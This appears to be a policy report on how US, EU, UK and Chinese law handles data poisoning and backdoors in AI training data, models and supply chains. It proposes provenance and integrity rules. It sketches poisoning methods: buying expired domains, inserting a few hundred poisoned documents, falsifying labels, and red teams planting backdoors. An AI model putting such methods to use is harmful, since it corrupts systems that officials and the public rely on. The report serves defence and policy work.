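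The agencies identify three risks. The first is bad data from outside suppliers, including images from expired web domains like the ones Carlini and colleagues bought. The second is deliberate poisoning. The third is drift, in which the data a system receives gradually diverges from the data it learned from. Drift usually has no malicious cause, but attackers can exploit it. It gives an agency a reason to monitor its system's accuracy even if the agency thinks sabotage is unlikely.

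Much of the advice is to use the tools covered in the previous section. Organisations should record where data came from, check it with hashes, sign each revision and keep a signed log whose entries can't be changed or removed. Other recommendations, such as encryption and secure deletion, protect the secrecy of data more than its accuracy. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that none of the practices is specific to AI.

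The boldest recommendation is that buyers require dataset and model providers to certify formally that their data is free from compromise. No careful provider could honestly sign such a certificate for a dataset scraped from the web, because 250 poisoned documents might be hidden among many millions. Buyers who insisted on one might lose careful suppliers and keep those willing to sign without knowing whether it was true. The certificate would still have some legal value, because it would give the buyer a claim against the provider if the data turned out to be compromised. A provider could more honestly certify what it had checked and how.

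NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI, by Vassilev and colleagues, is also voluntary, and so is its profile for applying the agency's general cybersecurity framework to AI. NIST published a preliminary draft of the profile in December 2025.

Contracts can make advice like this compulsory. National Law Review reports that defence contractors must still meet NIST's Special Publication 800-171, a set of controls for protecting sensitive information, because a clause in their contracts requires it. Congress told the Secretary to draw on the same series of NIST publications for the Section 1513 framework. A recommendation that is voluntary now could therefore be a condition of doing business with the Pentagon in a few years, and suppliers who object to one have reason to raise their objections with NIST before then.

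### What Congress and the Pentagon are considering

#### A duty to report poisoning

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656) on 2 June 2026, and the Senate referred it to the Armed Services Committee. Much of the bill limits how the military may use AI, for instance by banning its use to select nuclear targets. The bill would also require a senior official to approve high-risk uses, such as support for lethal targeting, after realistic tests that include attacks "where feasible". Approved systems would need logs and a fallback plan in case they are compromised.

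Another part of the bill would create a duty to report security incidents. It would bind companies that develop or provide "frontier" models to the department, meaning large models that the Secretary designates as important to national security. They would have to report two kinds of incident relevant here within 72 hours of discovery:

- a compromise of the software, hardware, cloud, data or other supply chain behind a model, if it "could reasonably affect" the security or reliability of what the department receives;
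- "poisoning, corruption, manipulation, or unauthorized alteration" of training data, fine-tuning data, documents used in retrieval, or several other parts of the system.

The Pentagon would pass these reports to the NSA and Cyber Command, among others, and notify Congress within seven days. A report could therefore lead to the kind of recall described earlier.

The definition of poisoning has no threshold of seriousness. Read literally, it would require a covered company to report a single altered picture found in a web scrape, even one that an artist had treated with Nightshade. A large developer might find such pictures every day. The Secretary would have to issue guidance on which incidents are material, and could use it to exclude trivial cases. Without sensible guidance, companies would either submit huge numbers of reports or avoid looking too closely, since the reporting deadline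 runs only from when they discover an incident.

A company would have 72 hours to report poisoned data but seven days to report a backdoor. Someone who finds a backdoor will often not know whether poisoned data caused it, so the company may not know which deadline applies.

The bill would also leave out smaller suppliers. A labelling contractor that supplies no frontier model of its own would not have to report 90 falsified labels, but a frontier developer that had hired the contractor and found the labels would have to report them.

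#### The next defence act

Congress could add some or all of this to the NDAA for fiscal year 2027. In November 2026 the House and Senate were still negotiating the final text, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. Defense Daily's *Kaine* reports that Senator Tim Kaine expected them to settle it together with defence spending.

Earlier documents from both chambers emphasise speed. A House Armed Services subcommittee draft included an "Artificial Intelligence Model Rapid Deployment Framework". The Senate Armed Services Committee's summary listed faster software procurement and a new under secretary who would be responsible for cybersecurity and serve as the department's chief information officer. A single senior official might clarify who is responsible for the policies Congress ordered in 2025. Neither chamber's plans are final.

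#### Foreign owners

The Pentagon proposed a rule in May 2026 that would make many more contractors disclose foreign ownership and influence. According to National Law Review's *CUI, FOCI, Quantum, and CMMC* (2026), it would cover contracts and subcontracts above $5 million, even those that involve no classified information. That could expose a foreign front company among the Pentagon's data suppliers. However, a data-labelling contract may well be worth less than $5 million, and the rule would generally exempt commercial products, the form in which most AI companies sell their models. A designated official could still demand disclosure for some commercial contracts involving sensitive data or systems.

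### How far upstream the duties reach

All these duties depend on a contract with the government or on an agency's own decision about what to use. They weaken with each step back towards the point where poisoned data is likely to enter. The table covers only the laws, rules and bills discussed above.

| Resource | Duties now in force | Duties that Congress has ordered or is considering | What remains uncovered |
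|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | None for the people who maintain them | Section 1513 could make defence contractors check or protect the data they train on | Maintainers without a contract, and anyone who posts poisoned material |
| Model repositories | None for the platforms as hosts of public models; defence agencies and contractors may not use DeepSeek's models, wherever they get them | Section 6603 calls for testing standards for public models on classified intelligence systems | Uploaders, and downloads by civilian agencies |
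| Cloud providers | FedRAMP review for most federal use; the GSA clause, if they supply a language model or handle government data for the supplier | Section 1513, if they store or host AI for the Pentagon | What other companies' models and stored public datasets contain |
| Model vendors | The GSA clause, "unbiased AI" terms and the DeepSeek ban, depending on the buyer | Section 1513; incident reports under S. 4656 for frontier models | Any general promise that training data was clean |
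| Labelling contractors | The GSA clause, if they work for a covered supplier and handle government data | Section 1513, if they develop AI under a Pentagon contract or the new rules extend to subcontractors | Labels that a civilian agency buys separately |

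## How do the European Union, the United Kingdom and China deal with poisoned data?

The European Union has a binding law that mentions data poisoning, but the relevant article will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The United Kingdom has more specific guidance, but it is voluntary. China already enforces rules on training data, though they cover the data's content more than tampering. As in the United States, nearly all the duties fall on whoever builds or sells an AI system.

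| Instrument | Main duty | Whom it binds | Who enforces it | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 10 and 15 | Manage data quality; defend against data and model poisoning | Providers of high-risk systems | National authorities; the EU's AI Office for some systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 53 and 55 | Document training data; protect the most powerful models and report serious incidents | Makers of general-purpose models | AI Office | 2 August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
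| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Build secure products, check components and fix flaws | Manufacturers of commercial software and hardware | National authorities | 11 September 2026 for reporting; 11 December 2027 for the rest |
| UK code of practice | Record where public training data came from; check outside models | Organisations that choose to follow it | Nobody | Published 31 January 2025 |
| China's generative AI measures and national standard | Use lawful sources; screen training data | Companies offering generative AI to the public | Cyberspace Administration of China and other ministries | 15 August 2023; standard from 1 November 2025 |

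### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess visa applications. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A public agency that builds a system for itself counts as a provider. Companies outside the EU that sell systems there also count, as the law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out.

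The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, so it excludes many of the systems that worry Hershkovitz. Its high-risk rules would cover a visa office's assistant, but probably not a European version of the export-control office's assistant, because ranking licence applications is not on the list of high-risk uses.

#### Data quality and cybersecurity

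Under Article 10, providers of high-risk systems must have suitable practices for collecting, labelling and cleaning data, and must consider where it came from. The European Commission's *Article 10* also requires data to be "to the best extent possible, free of errors". It doesn't mention poisoning, but a deliberately false label is still an error, so a visa office would have to try to find 90 bad labels among 20,000. The office could easily miss a group of applicants who file honest applications in the same peculiar wording, because those applications contain no errors.

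Providers must also look for biases that could harm people or lead to illegal discrimination. These checks could expose the kind of poisoning that Hershkovitz imagined, in which a model marks one minority's posts as high-risk, but testers would need to know which posts came from that minority. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law of July 2026, lets more organisations, including those that use a system they did not build, process sensitive personal data for such tests where strictly necessary.

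The European Commission's *Article 15* explicitly covers poisoning. It requires a provider's defences to include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks on training data or pre-trained components. It sets no minimum level of protection, so a provider that had filtered its data and tested its model could comply and still sell a model with a backdoor. This is hard to avoid as long as nobody can prove that a large model has no backdoor.

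The article is less clear about which attackers it covers. It requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit "system vulnerabilities", which plainly covers an intruder who swaps a model's weights. But a labeller who falsifies labels is authorised to write them, and a model's maker who plants a backdoor may not be a third party. The sentence on poisoning doesn't repeat those limits, so a court could read it more broadly. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find shortcomings in Article 15 and in the equivalent rule for the most powerful models, and hope to inform the technical standards that will fill in the details.

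The article also doesn't make clear whether it covers retrieval. A false web page that an assistant looks up is not training data, but a regulator might treat it as an input designed to cause a mistake. The article is clearer about feedback. If a system keeps learning after it goes into service, its provider must reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The feedback step in the export-control office carries that risk.

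#### How the Omnibus moved the dates

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Omnibus delayed them for many systems. Systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as visa assessment, now have until 2 December 2027. AI systems that are regulated products or safety components of them, such as software in medical devices, have until 2 August 2028.

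Legislators gave late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities and testing bodies as reasons. The point about standards has some merit for poisoning, because Article 15 doesn't specify which filters or tests are enough. Without a standard, a provider can't be sure what a regulator will accept.

Systems already in use when the rules start are exempt unless their design changes significantly. But providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A visa assistant that a ministry starts using in November 2027 and never redesigns could therefore run for almost three years before Article 15 applies to it.

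National authorities will enforce most of the high-risk rules. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises some systems, including those built on a general-purpose model from the same developer. It must publish its decisions, including the companies' names and any penalties.

The Omnibus also allows fines for suppliers further back in the chain. The Act already required the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its components or services to agree in writing on what information and help the suppliers will give. Companies that break that rule can now be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower ceilings for small companies. A firm that sold labelling services to a visa office might well be covered. If so, it would have to help the office comply, but it wouldn't have to guarantee its labels.

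#### General-purpose models

Makers of general-purpose models have had duties since 2 August 2025, as the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out. Models already on the market by then have until August 2027. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives a rough test for what counts: a model that can generate language, or images or video from text, and took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. Training usually takes about six operations per weight per token, so the largest model in the 250-document experiment needed about

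6 × 13 billion × 260 billion ≈ 2 × 10²²,

or a fifth of the threshold. The models behind commercial chatbots are far above it.

Article 53 requires model makers to keep technical documentation for the AI Office and to give a version of it to organisations that build systems on their models. The AI Office's version (Annex XI) and the system builders' version (Annex XII) must both include where the training data came from and how the maker curated it. The AI Office's version must also describe measures to detect unsuitable sources. A European agency that built its own assistant could ask for the system builders' version, which is more than it could get under the American rules. But the European Commission's *Article 53* also protects trade secrets, so the maker might supply only a general description.

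Makers of free, open-source models are exempt from both documentation duties unless the model is powerful enough to pose "systemic risk". An agency that downloads an exempt model is therefore guaranteed less documentation than one that buys a closed model, although it can examine the open model's weights.

Every maker, open-source or not, must publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission designed the summary to improve transparency and help people such as copyright holders exercise their rights. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the summary must list the websites that supplied the most data. This would help a newspaper learn whether a company had trained on its articles, but it would rarely help trace poisoned data, because an attacker who buys an expired domain may control only a few pictures, too few to put the site on the list.

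Article 55 of the AI Act places extra duties on developers of models with systemic risk. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, according to the text of *Article 55* published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The article doesn't mention poisoning. Protecting the infrastructure would keep intruders away from the weights, but poisoned web pages enter through the developer's own crawler. The Act also defines a serious incident by the harm it causes, such as a death or disruption of critical infrastructure. A company that found 250 poisoned documents before anyone came to harm would therefore probably not have to report them, whereas the bill before the US Senate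 would require a report.

### Open-source projects under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, another EU law of 2024, covers software and hardware that companies put on the market. Its main duties, which apply from 11 December 2027, require manufacturers to fix security flaws, check the components they use and keep a software bill of materials. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are exploiting.

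A volunteer who publishes open-source code without making money from it has no duties under this law. A company that puts the code into a product it sells is responsible for the whole product, including the volunteer's part. Foundations and similar bodies that provide lasting support for open-source software meant for commercial use count as "stewards". They must have a cybersecurity policy, cooperate with the authorities and meet some reporting duties, but the authorities cannot fine them.

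The law mostly does not cover model repositories. Its preamble states that hosting software on an open repository does not in itself put it on the market. Hugging Face would therefore not take on a distributor's duties for files that users upload, although it could be responsible for software that it supplies commercially. It is also doubtful that the law covers a file of weights on its own, because it defines software as computer code. A dataset of pictures fits that definition even less well. A company that sells an app containing a model could not use this argument, since the app is plainly software.

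If a high-risk AI system also falls under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act and meets that law's security requirements, regulators will treat it as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. The manufacturer's risk assessment for such a system must consider AI-specific attacks such as data poisoning.

### The United Kingdom's voluntary code

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) has 13 principles, from staff training to the disposal of old models. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, but the requirements apply only to organisations that choose to follow the code, and no regulator enforces them. The code applies to every sector, with no exception for defence, so a British ministry could adopt it for military systems that the EU's AI Act would exclude.

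#### Training data

The code warns that public training data might be poisoned and that developers will probably find out after training, "if at all". It therefore requires developers to document how they obtained public data, where it came from and how they used it. The record should include at least the source, such as a page's web address, and the date and time of collection.

The download date makes the record much more useful. Suppose investigators learn that an attacker bought an expired domain on 1 March. A developer with only a list of addresses knows that it took pictures from that domain, but not whether it did so before the attacker bought it. With dates, it can rule out everything it downloaded before March and check only the rest. The dates would help less if someone had poisoned a page years earlier and nobody knew when.

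The code also requires organisations to check whatever data and inputs they can access, and to repeat the checks when they revise a model in response to user feedback. That would cover the export-control office's feedback step, although the code doesn't specify how thorough the checks must be.

#### Supply chains

Developers and "system operators", the organisations that deploy AI, must assess the security of outside components and re-run evaluations on any released model they intend to use. Developers must publish hashes of the model components they share. An operator that chooses a poorly documented model must assess the risk, add protections and justify the choice in a document that it shows to users. Read strictly, this rule would apply often, because most of the popular models that Erfan and colleagues examined named no training dataset.

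Another provision requires developers who identify a security threat they cannot resolve to tell system operators, who must tell users. This would be awkward for developers of large models because, taken literally, it means they should all warn their customers that nobody can rule out a backdoor. A warning that came with every product would soon lose its effect, but it would at least correct the impression that a model in a cloud catalogue has passed an inspection.

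Under the code, organisations should also delete data and configuration details when they retire a system, which could hinder a later investigation, as the American GSA clause could.

#### From code to standard

The government meant the code to become an international standard. Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which the government commissioned, gives examples of how to comply and identifies the planned standard as TS 104 223. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) published that standard in 2025 and has since issued a European standard, EN 304 223, with the same 13 principles. Batzolis and colleagues describe EN 304 223 as high-level guidance that doesn't analyse security stage by stage.

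The ETSI standard is voluntary too, though a buyer can make it binding by putting it into a contract. Complying with it doesn't give a company the legal presumption that it has met the AI Act. For high-risk systems, only standards that the Commission has formally recognised for this purpose give that presumption, and the Commission asked two other European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them.

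### China's rules on training data

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued them with six other government bodies. The measures apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. Organisations that develop or use AI without offering it to the public are exempt, so the measures would not cover a model that the armed forces built for their own analysts.

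In China, companies must use data and base models from lawful sources, and take effective measures to make training data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. They must write clear rules for labellers and check samples of their work. Inspectors can demand an explanation of where training data came from, how much there is and how people labelled it. A service that could influence public opinion also needs a security assessment and must register with the regulator. The authorities can therefore ask about a chatbot's data before its launch and delay its release.

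#### The 5% threshold

A February 2024 technical document from China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, added a numerical limit. A company must assess a source before collecting data from it, and may not use the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal or unhealthy". It must check the data against the same limit after collection. The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025, kept the limit. The standard is formally a recommendation, but companies have good reason to follow it because officials refer to such standards when they assess a service.

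The 2024 document also requires people to inspect a random sample of at least 4,000 items from the whole training set, of which at least 96% must pass. If a training set of one million documents contained 250 poisoned ones, a sample of 4,000 would include one of them on average, with a 37% chance of including none. Even if an inspector recognised a poisoned document, the set could still pass, because up to 160 of the 4,000 items may be bad. The rule limits the share of bad material in a training set, but it is nearly useless against a small, deliberate insertion.

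#### Content control and integrity

The threshold is mainly a tool for controlling content. "Illegal or unhealthy" information includes obscenity, rumours that disturb public order, and anything the authorities consider a threat to state power or national unity. An accurate, unaltered foreign news archive could fail the test because of its reporting on Chinese politics. The test could also let through a dataset full of hidden triggers if the text around them was inoffensive.

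Other requirements do help protect integrity. The 2024 document tells companies to keep records of data they collect themselves, and contracts or licences for data from others. The same person may not label and review data within one task, and a reviewer must approve every label used to train the model for safety. Reviewing every label would give the export-control office a much better chance of catching its dishonest labeller than a 5% spot check would. The document also calls for regular security audits of the code and development tools.

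Chinese officials often treat the two aims as one. TC260's 2024 AI Safety Governance Framework puts "improper content and poisoning" in training data under a single heading. On 5 August 2025 the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, published a warning about poisoned data that covered false information, fabricated content and biased opinions. It also described how AI-generated falsehoods can end up in the training data of later models. Much of this is poor data quality rather than poisoning under the NIST taxonomy's definition, because it includes falsehoods that nobody intended to affect a model.

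The ministry warned that harmful output rises by 11.2% when 0.01% of training data is false text, and by 7.2% when 0.001% is. These figures appear to come from an experiment by Alber and colleagues with medical misinformation. They are evidence that small doses can matter, which fits the results of Souly and colleagues, but they are not general rates for every subject or model. The warning imposed no new duties but urged stricter control of data sources under existing laws, along with risk assessments and regular cleaning of contaminated data.

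The rules' mixed aims make them hard to copy as a whole. A democracy could separate labellers from reviewers without political difficulty. But the 5% limit would require an official list of unacceptable content, and an agency that filtered its data by such a list might remove evidence its analysts need.

### Do the duties reach the dataset or repository itself?

None of the three legally requires the maintainers of a free public dataset to protect it against poisoning. According to the European Commission's *Recital 89* to the AI Act, people who release tools or components under a free and open-source licence should not have to meet the duties that apply to other suppliers, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The EU only encourages them to publish documentation such as data sheets. For example, LAION's maintainers could stop publishing hashes without breaking the AI Act.

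Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that under the Commission's guidelines, the provider of a general-purpose model is whoever develops it and places it on the market, even if the model is hosted on someone else's repository. A repository such as Hugging Face therefore has a provider's duties only for its own models.

Repositories have some duties as websites. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting companies to let people report illegal content, and Chinese platforms must remove content that the state prohibits. Both rules concern material that is unlawful to publish, but a poisoned dataset may contain nothing illegal, and the host may be unable to tell that it is poisoned.

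The UK code comes closest to addressing the dataset itself. It defines a "data custodian" as anyone who controls permissions for data used in AI and the integrity of that data, and states that some of the data comes from public databases. LAION's maintainers seem to fit the definition. Custodians are supposed to keep an inventory, track versions and check their data, but the code is voluntary, and a volunteer group outside Britain may not know about it. The code probably doesn't apply to a platform that only offers other people's models, because organisations that sell or offer models without developing or deploying them are "not likely to be in scope".

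Batzolis and colleagues found a similar gap when they sorted the provisions of the EU's AI Act, NIST's risk framework and an international management standard by stage of development. Requirements to produce evidence, such as logs and reports, cluster around the release and use of a system. Developers choose training data much earlier, when regulators can see least. The researchers classified the texts themselves and did not measure how companies behave. They also did not examine China's inspection powers, which are a partial exception.

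Developers can put some pressure on a dataset's maintainers by refusing to use it. China's threshold requires developers to refuse sources with too much prohibited content, and a European provider might drop a dataset whose origin it could not document. But LAION gives its list away, so its maintainers lose no income when a company stops downloading it, and nobody would pay them for the time it takes to publish better records.

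## What could a mandatory integrity and provenance rule look like?

None of the laws described so far covers data all the way from its source to the official who relies on it. A rule that did so could require records that someone can check, and penalise suppliers who falsify them. It could not sensibly require clean data, because nobody can prove that a large dataset or model is clean. Two earlier American schemes, one for software and one for defence contractors' security, show how slow and expensive the checking can become.

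### Six choices

Lawmakers would first have to decide whom the rule should bind. An agency can bind itself by policy, and its vendors and cloud provider by contract. Binding a repository such as Hugging Face would probably require legislation, since it usually has no contract with the agency. The maintainers of a free dataset are the hardest to regulate, because they may be volunteers in another country who would take the dataset down rather than do the paperwork. A rule could avoid this problem by putting the duty on whoever trains on the dataset.

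The rule also needs a way to identify the systems that matter. The Pentagon's certification scheme for contractors, CMMC, has levels that depend on the type and sensitivity of the information a company handles, according to the department's chief information officer. That makes sense for protecting secrets, but for poisoning a better measure is the harm a wrong answer would do, judged for each use of a system rather than for each product. The analyst who misidentified the Chinese ship's cargo used a chatbot, so a rule that classed chatbots as harmless writing aids would have missed the most dangerous use of one reported so far.

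The rule could require suppliers to provide evidence of where their data and models came from, whether anyone has changed them since, and how they performed in tests. Software can check a hash automatically, but a long description of a company's "data governance" needs an expert reader. The form should also let suppliers answer "unknown", because they will guess if the rule treats that answer as a failure. Officials at the July 2025 meeting that Hamer and colleagues summarised wanted software suppliers to be able to mark items as redacted or unknown.

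Suppliers can check themselves cheaply, outside assessors cost more, and the government has few staff to do the checking. One official at the meeting had stopped relying on a vendor's list of components and instead asked for the source code and generated a list from it. An inspector can't rebuild a trained model this way and would have to sample the training data records instead.

If the deadline for reporting an incident starts when a company confirms poisoning, it might never start, because poisoning is so difficult to confirm. A better rule would require a short notice on reasonable suspicion and a fuller account later, though this would produce some false alarms. Companies would want legal protection in return. Participants at the 2025 meeting said that sharing information about vulnerabilities can expose an organisation to lawsuits, and cited the Securities and Exchange Commission's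 case against SolarWinds. Banerjee and Aarne add that existing exemptions from antitrust law may not cover AI developers who tell competitors about poisoning attacks.

Penalties should depend on what a supplier can control. A company that kept honest records and still delivered a poisoned model may have been deceived by a clever attacker, and fining it would discourage other companies from looking for poisoning. Suppliers do control whether their records are honest, so the rule should penalise false ones. NCMBC's *CMMC Updates*, from a business-support centre in North Carolina, notes that a contractor's signed statement about its cybersecurity is a representation to the government, so its accuracy matters more when nobody else checks. Because a fine doesn't give the agency a working system, the rule should also require suppliers to help with repairs, for instance by keeping older versions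 of a model available.

### Purchase conditions that suppliers pass down

Under the simplest rule, an agency writes integrity conditions into its contract, and the supplier must include the same conditions in its contracts with subcontractors. This needs no new regulator. Section 1513 of the December 2025 defence act takes this approach. The law firm Crowell & Moring thinks the Pentagon buys so much that its terms may become a de facto standard for AI companies outside defence.

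A standard clause would help small agencies most. Officials at the 2025 meeting wanted any wording they could cite when a vendor refused to list its components.

Instructions from the government do not always reach subcontractors. In summer 2026, after the Pentagon had paused part of CMMC, the assessment company Redspin surveyed defence firms. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports that 76.6% of subcontractors had heard nothing about the pause from the company above them. A warning about a poisoned dataset might also fail to reach them. Subcontractors can also still face requirements that the government has paused, since only 23.3% of prime contractors, the firms that deal with the Pentagon directly, were relaxing those requirements for them.

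Nobody signs a contract to scrape a web page or download a free dataset, so for such data a buyer can require only that whoever collected it recorded what they took and when.

### A government store of vetted resources

Lohn proposed in 2021 that the government keep its own copies of the resources it depends on most. Each defence or intelligence project would list its components, including datasets, models and code libraries. Officials would combine these lists into one showing the resources that critical systems use most often. Researchers would score each resource for security and reliability, as Google already did for its own projects, and agencies would download "known-good" versions from a trusted source. NIST would write the evaluation guidelines. As a cheaper alternative, Lohn suggested publishing only the combined list, with a hash for each resource.

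Lohn did not propose making the store compulsory, but a government could do so by requiring high-consequence systems to use approved versions unless a named official signs an exception.

Staff who used the store would be safe from expired domains, misspelt package names and impostors such as the fake Privacy Filter. The store's managers could recall a bad version quickly because they would know which agencies had taken it. But no evaluator can establish that a large language model is "known-good". A backdoored model that got past the evaluators would reach many agencies with the government's approval, which would give staff less reason to doubt it.

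Approved versions also go out of date. Lohn counted 34 vulnerabilities from 2020 on the security page of the machine-learning library TensorFlow. If the store had approved a copy that January and never updated it, agencies using it in December would have lacked a year's fixes. The store therefore needs permanent staff, and it suits code libraries and modest labelled datasets better than the web-scale text used to train chatbots.

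Lohn also wanted Congress to consider grants for securing public libraries, datasets and models where they are hosted. This would protect private users as well as agencies.

### Security duties for large repositories and clouds

Governments impose security duties on power companies because so many other people depend on them. Hershkovitz comes closest to making this argument for AI. Besides counting repositories and cloud platforms as part of the attack surface, he wants states to coordinate governance across the whole supply chain, but he doesn't draft any duties. A law for platforms above a certain size might require them to:

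- verify the identity of anyone whose model or dataset passes, say, 10,000 downloads;
- scan every uploaded file, including scripts and templates, before others can download it;
- hash every version, and keep logs where an intruder can't alter them;
- report break-ins to the government;
- warn people who downloaded something that later proved harmful.

The identity check would have worked well against the fake Privacy Filter, because the inflated download count would have triggered it within hours. Scanning would have been less effective against the AI agent that JFrog caught, since its second trap had no weights for the usual scanners to inspect. The duty to warn users would be hard to meet, because people can download most public models without an account.

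Cloud providers know who their customers are, so they could easily send such warnings. The law could also require them to state in their catalogues what they have checked. An entry such as "scanned for malware; training data not examined" would cost almost nothing and would correct a common misunderstanding.

These duties would be worthwhile because they would make repositories safer to download from, but none of them would detect poisoned weights. A government that presented them as a cure for data poisoning would be overselling them.

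### Voluntary standards, shared warnings and government testing

Banerjee and Aarne prefer to avoid "heavy-handed regulation" and recommend four measures for developers of the most advanced models.

The first is a programme of red teams, which attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. Intelligence staff would try to break into a developer's networks. Specialist companies would be given access and try to plant backdoors, using copies of the training systems because an attack on a real training run could waste millions of dollars. The attackers would start with full access and knowledge of the defences, then gradually lose both in later rounds, to find out how much protection is enough. One or two companies would volunteer in the first year and two or three more in the second. The programme is inspired by Eligible Receiver, a 1997 exercise in which a National Security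 Agency team exposed serious weaknesses in military networks using only publicly available tools.

Banerjee and Aarne admit they don't know how to run such a test for poisoned pre-training data, because later training might remove the poison. This is a large gap, since an outsider who can't break in can only attack by publishing poisoned web pages.

Their second measure is a set of NIST standards with three levels of protection:

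| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Criminal groups and insiders | 10 people, up to $1 million |
| 2 | Ordinary operations by capable intelligence services | 100 people for a year, up to $10 million |
| 3 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people over several years, up to $1 billion |

This scale works for break-ins but works badly for web poisoning, which can be very cheap. Carlini and colleagues found that $60 a year would buy control of part of a major image dataset. A developer could keep out an intruder with a billion-dollar budget and still scrape a poisoned page. For poisoning, the standards' requirement to track where data came from would matter more than the security level.

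The third measure is a centre where developers, data-centre operators and security agencies exchange warnings. The White House's AI Action Plan already calls for such a centre, but for critical industries that use AI rather than the companies that build it. Banerjee and Aarne set no deadline for companies to report. Their last measure is government research on detecting tampered models, securing the infrastructure, and using models that nobody can fully trust. This work would start with three new programme managers.

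From the third year, the plan's red-team exercises could become compulsory for advanced developers that hold large federal contracts or that the government designates as critical infrastructure. Agencies could also use the NIST standards as a benchmark in procurement.

*Safeguarding AI*, a primer by Fatima for the R Street Institute, a think tank, also favours frameworks and resources over strict rules. Fatima worries about start-ups, which rely on other people's data and have little money for security. Her argument rests partly on the view that large models trained on diverse data may be harder to poison, but the 250-document experiment has since weakened that view. Her concern for small companies is still sound, and Banerjee and Aarne's plan, a programme for OpenAI and Google, does little for them and would not help a labelling contractor.

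### Controls where the data is made

Hershkovitz's most specific demand is that agencies require provenance and integrity controls while developers are still making datasets and models, "not only at the point of deployment". Controls applied at delivery may come too late, as with the export-control office's labels, which were signed but false.

Purchase conditions can meet this demand when an agency commissions the data, but a government store can't because it evaluates finished products. Banerjee and Aarne's proposal comes close to meeting it. Developers would save and sign a copy of the model at each stage of training, along with a record of its data sources, settings and test results, so that an investigator could work out the stage at which a backdoor first appeared.

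Early controls don't protect datasets that already exist. Hershkovitz seems aware of this, since one of his research questions is how to judge public datasets and model hubs "without imposing prohibitive burdens on innovation". A government could begin with the data it makes or pays for, which it can do without anyone's permission.

### What each control can stop

| Control | Malicious model file | File swapped in transit | Data poisoned at source | Insider change | Poisoned retrieval source |
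|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware scan and safe file format | Stops most | Only if the new file carries malware | No | No | No |
| Hash from a separate trusted source | No, if the original was malicious | Stops | Only changes made after hashing | Only changes made after hashing | No |
| Maker's signature | Exposes impostors, if users check the name | Stops | No | Exposes changes by anyone without the key | No |
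| Record of each item's source and date | No | No | Speeds recall | Helps trace the change | Helps, if it covers retrieved pages |
| Second person labels or approves | No | No | No | Stops most people acting alone | No |
| Narrow permissions and protected logs | Limits the damage | No | No | Limits and traces | No |
| Test for backdoors | No | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | No |
| Random human checks of answers | No | Catches some effects | Catches some effects | Catches some effects | Catches some effects |

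No control in the table reliably stops data poisoned at source, but source records and human checks limit the damage. A rule about poisoning therefore has to include them as well as hashes and signatures.

The rule's wording also matters, because a company could comply with a rule that only required "hashes" and get no protection from it. Lohn found that when machine-learning libraries checked downloads at all, they often used MD5, an old hashing method that lets an attacker make a harmless file and a malicious one with the same hash.

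### The precedent of software bills of materials

Hamer and colleagues describe a 2021 presidential order directing companies selling software to the federal government to supply a bill of materials. At their meeting four years later, officials agreed that compliance was still voluntary in practice.

Meanwhile, the government kept changing its requirements for suppliers. A 2022 memorandum pointed them to NIST's secure development practices. In 2023 CISA issued a form for chief executives to attest that their companies followed those practices. A 2025 order required machine-readable evidence instead, and another order soon withdrew that requirement because it had been poorly thought out.

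The quality of the lists also suffered. Participants recalled that no tools for making them existed in 2021, and by 2025 the tools still took effort to produce good ones. Many companies did only the minimum needed to comply. A typical list covered one component and left out the others it depended on. The AI equivalent would be naming the base model and omitting everything that went into it.

AI bills of materials are now about as mature as software bills of materials were in 2021. Tools for producing them exist, but Erfan and colleagues found that only 39% of popular models on Hugging Face named any training dataset. If a government made AI bills of materials mandatory now, many of those it received would be incomplete. It would do better to require a few items that suppliers can already provide, such as hashes and download dates, and add others as the tools improve.

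### The precedent of CMMC

CMMC has a longer and more expensive history. Nearly six years passed between the fiscal 2020 defence act that began it and the final rules. If the AI security framework under Section 1513 took as long, it would first bind contractors in late 2031.

The first phase let contractors assess themselves. The second phase, due on 10 November 2026, would have required many of them to get a certificate from an outside assessor. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, suspended the second phase on 13 July, as it announced in *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026).

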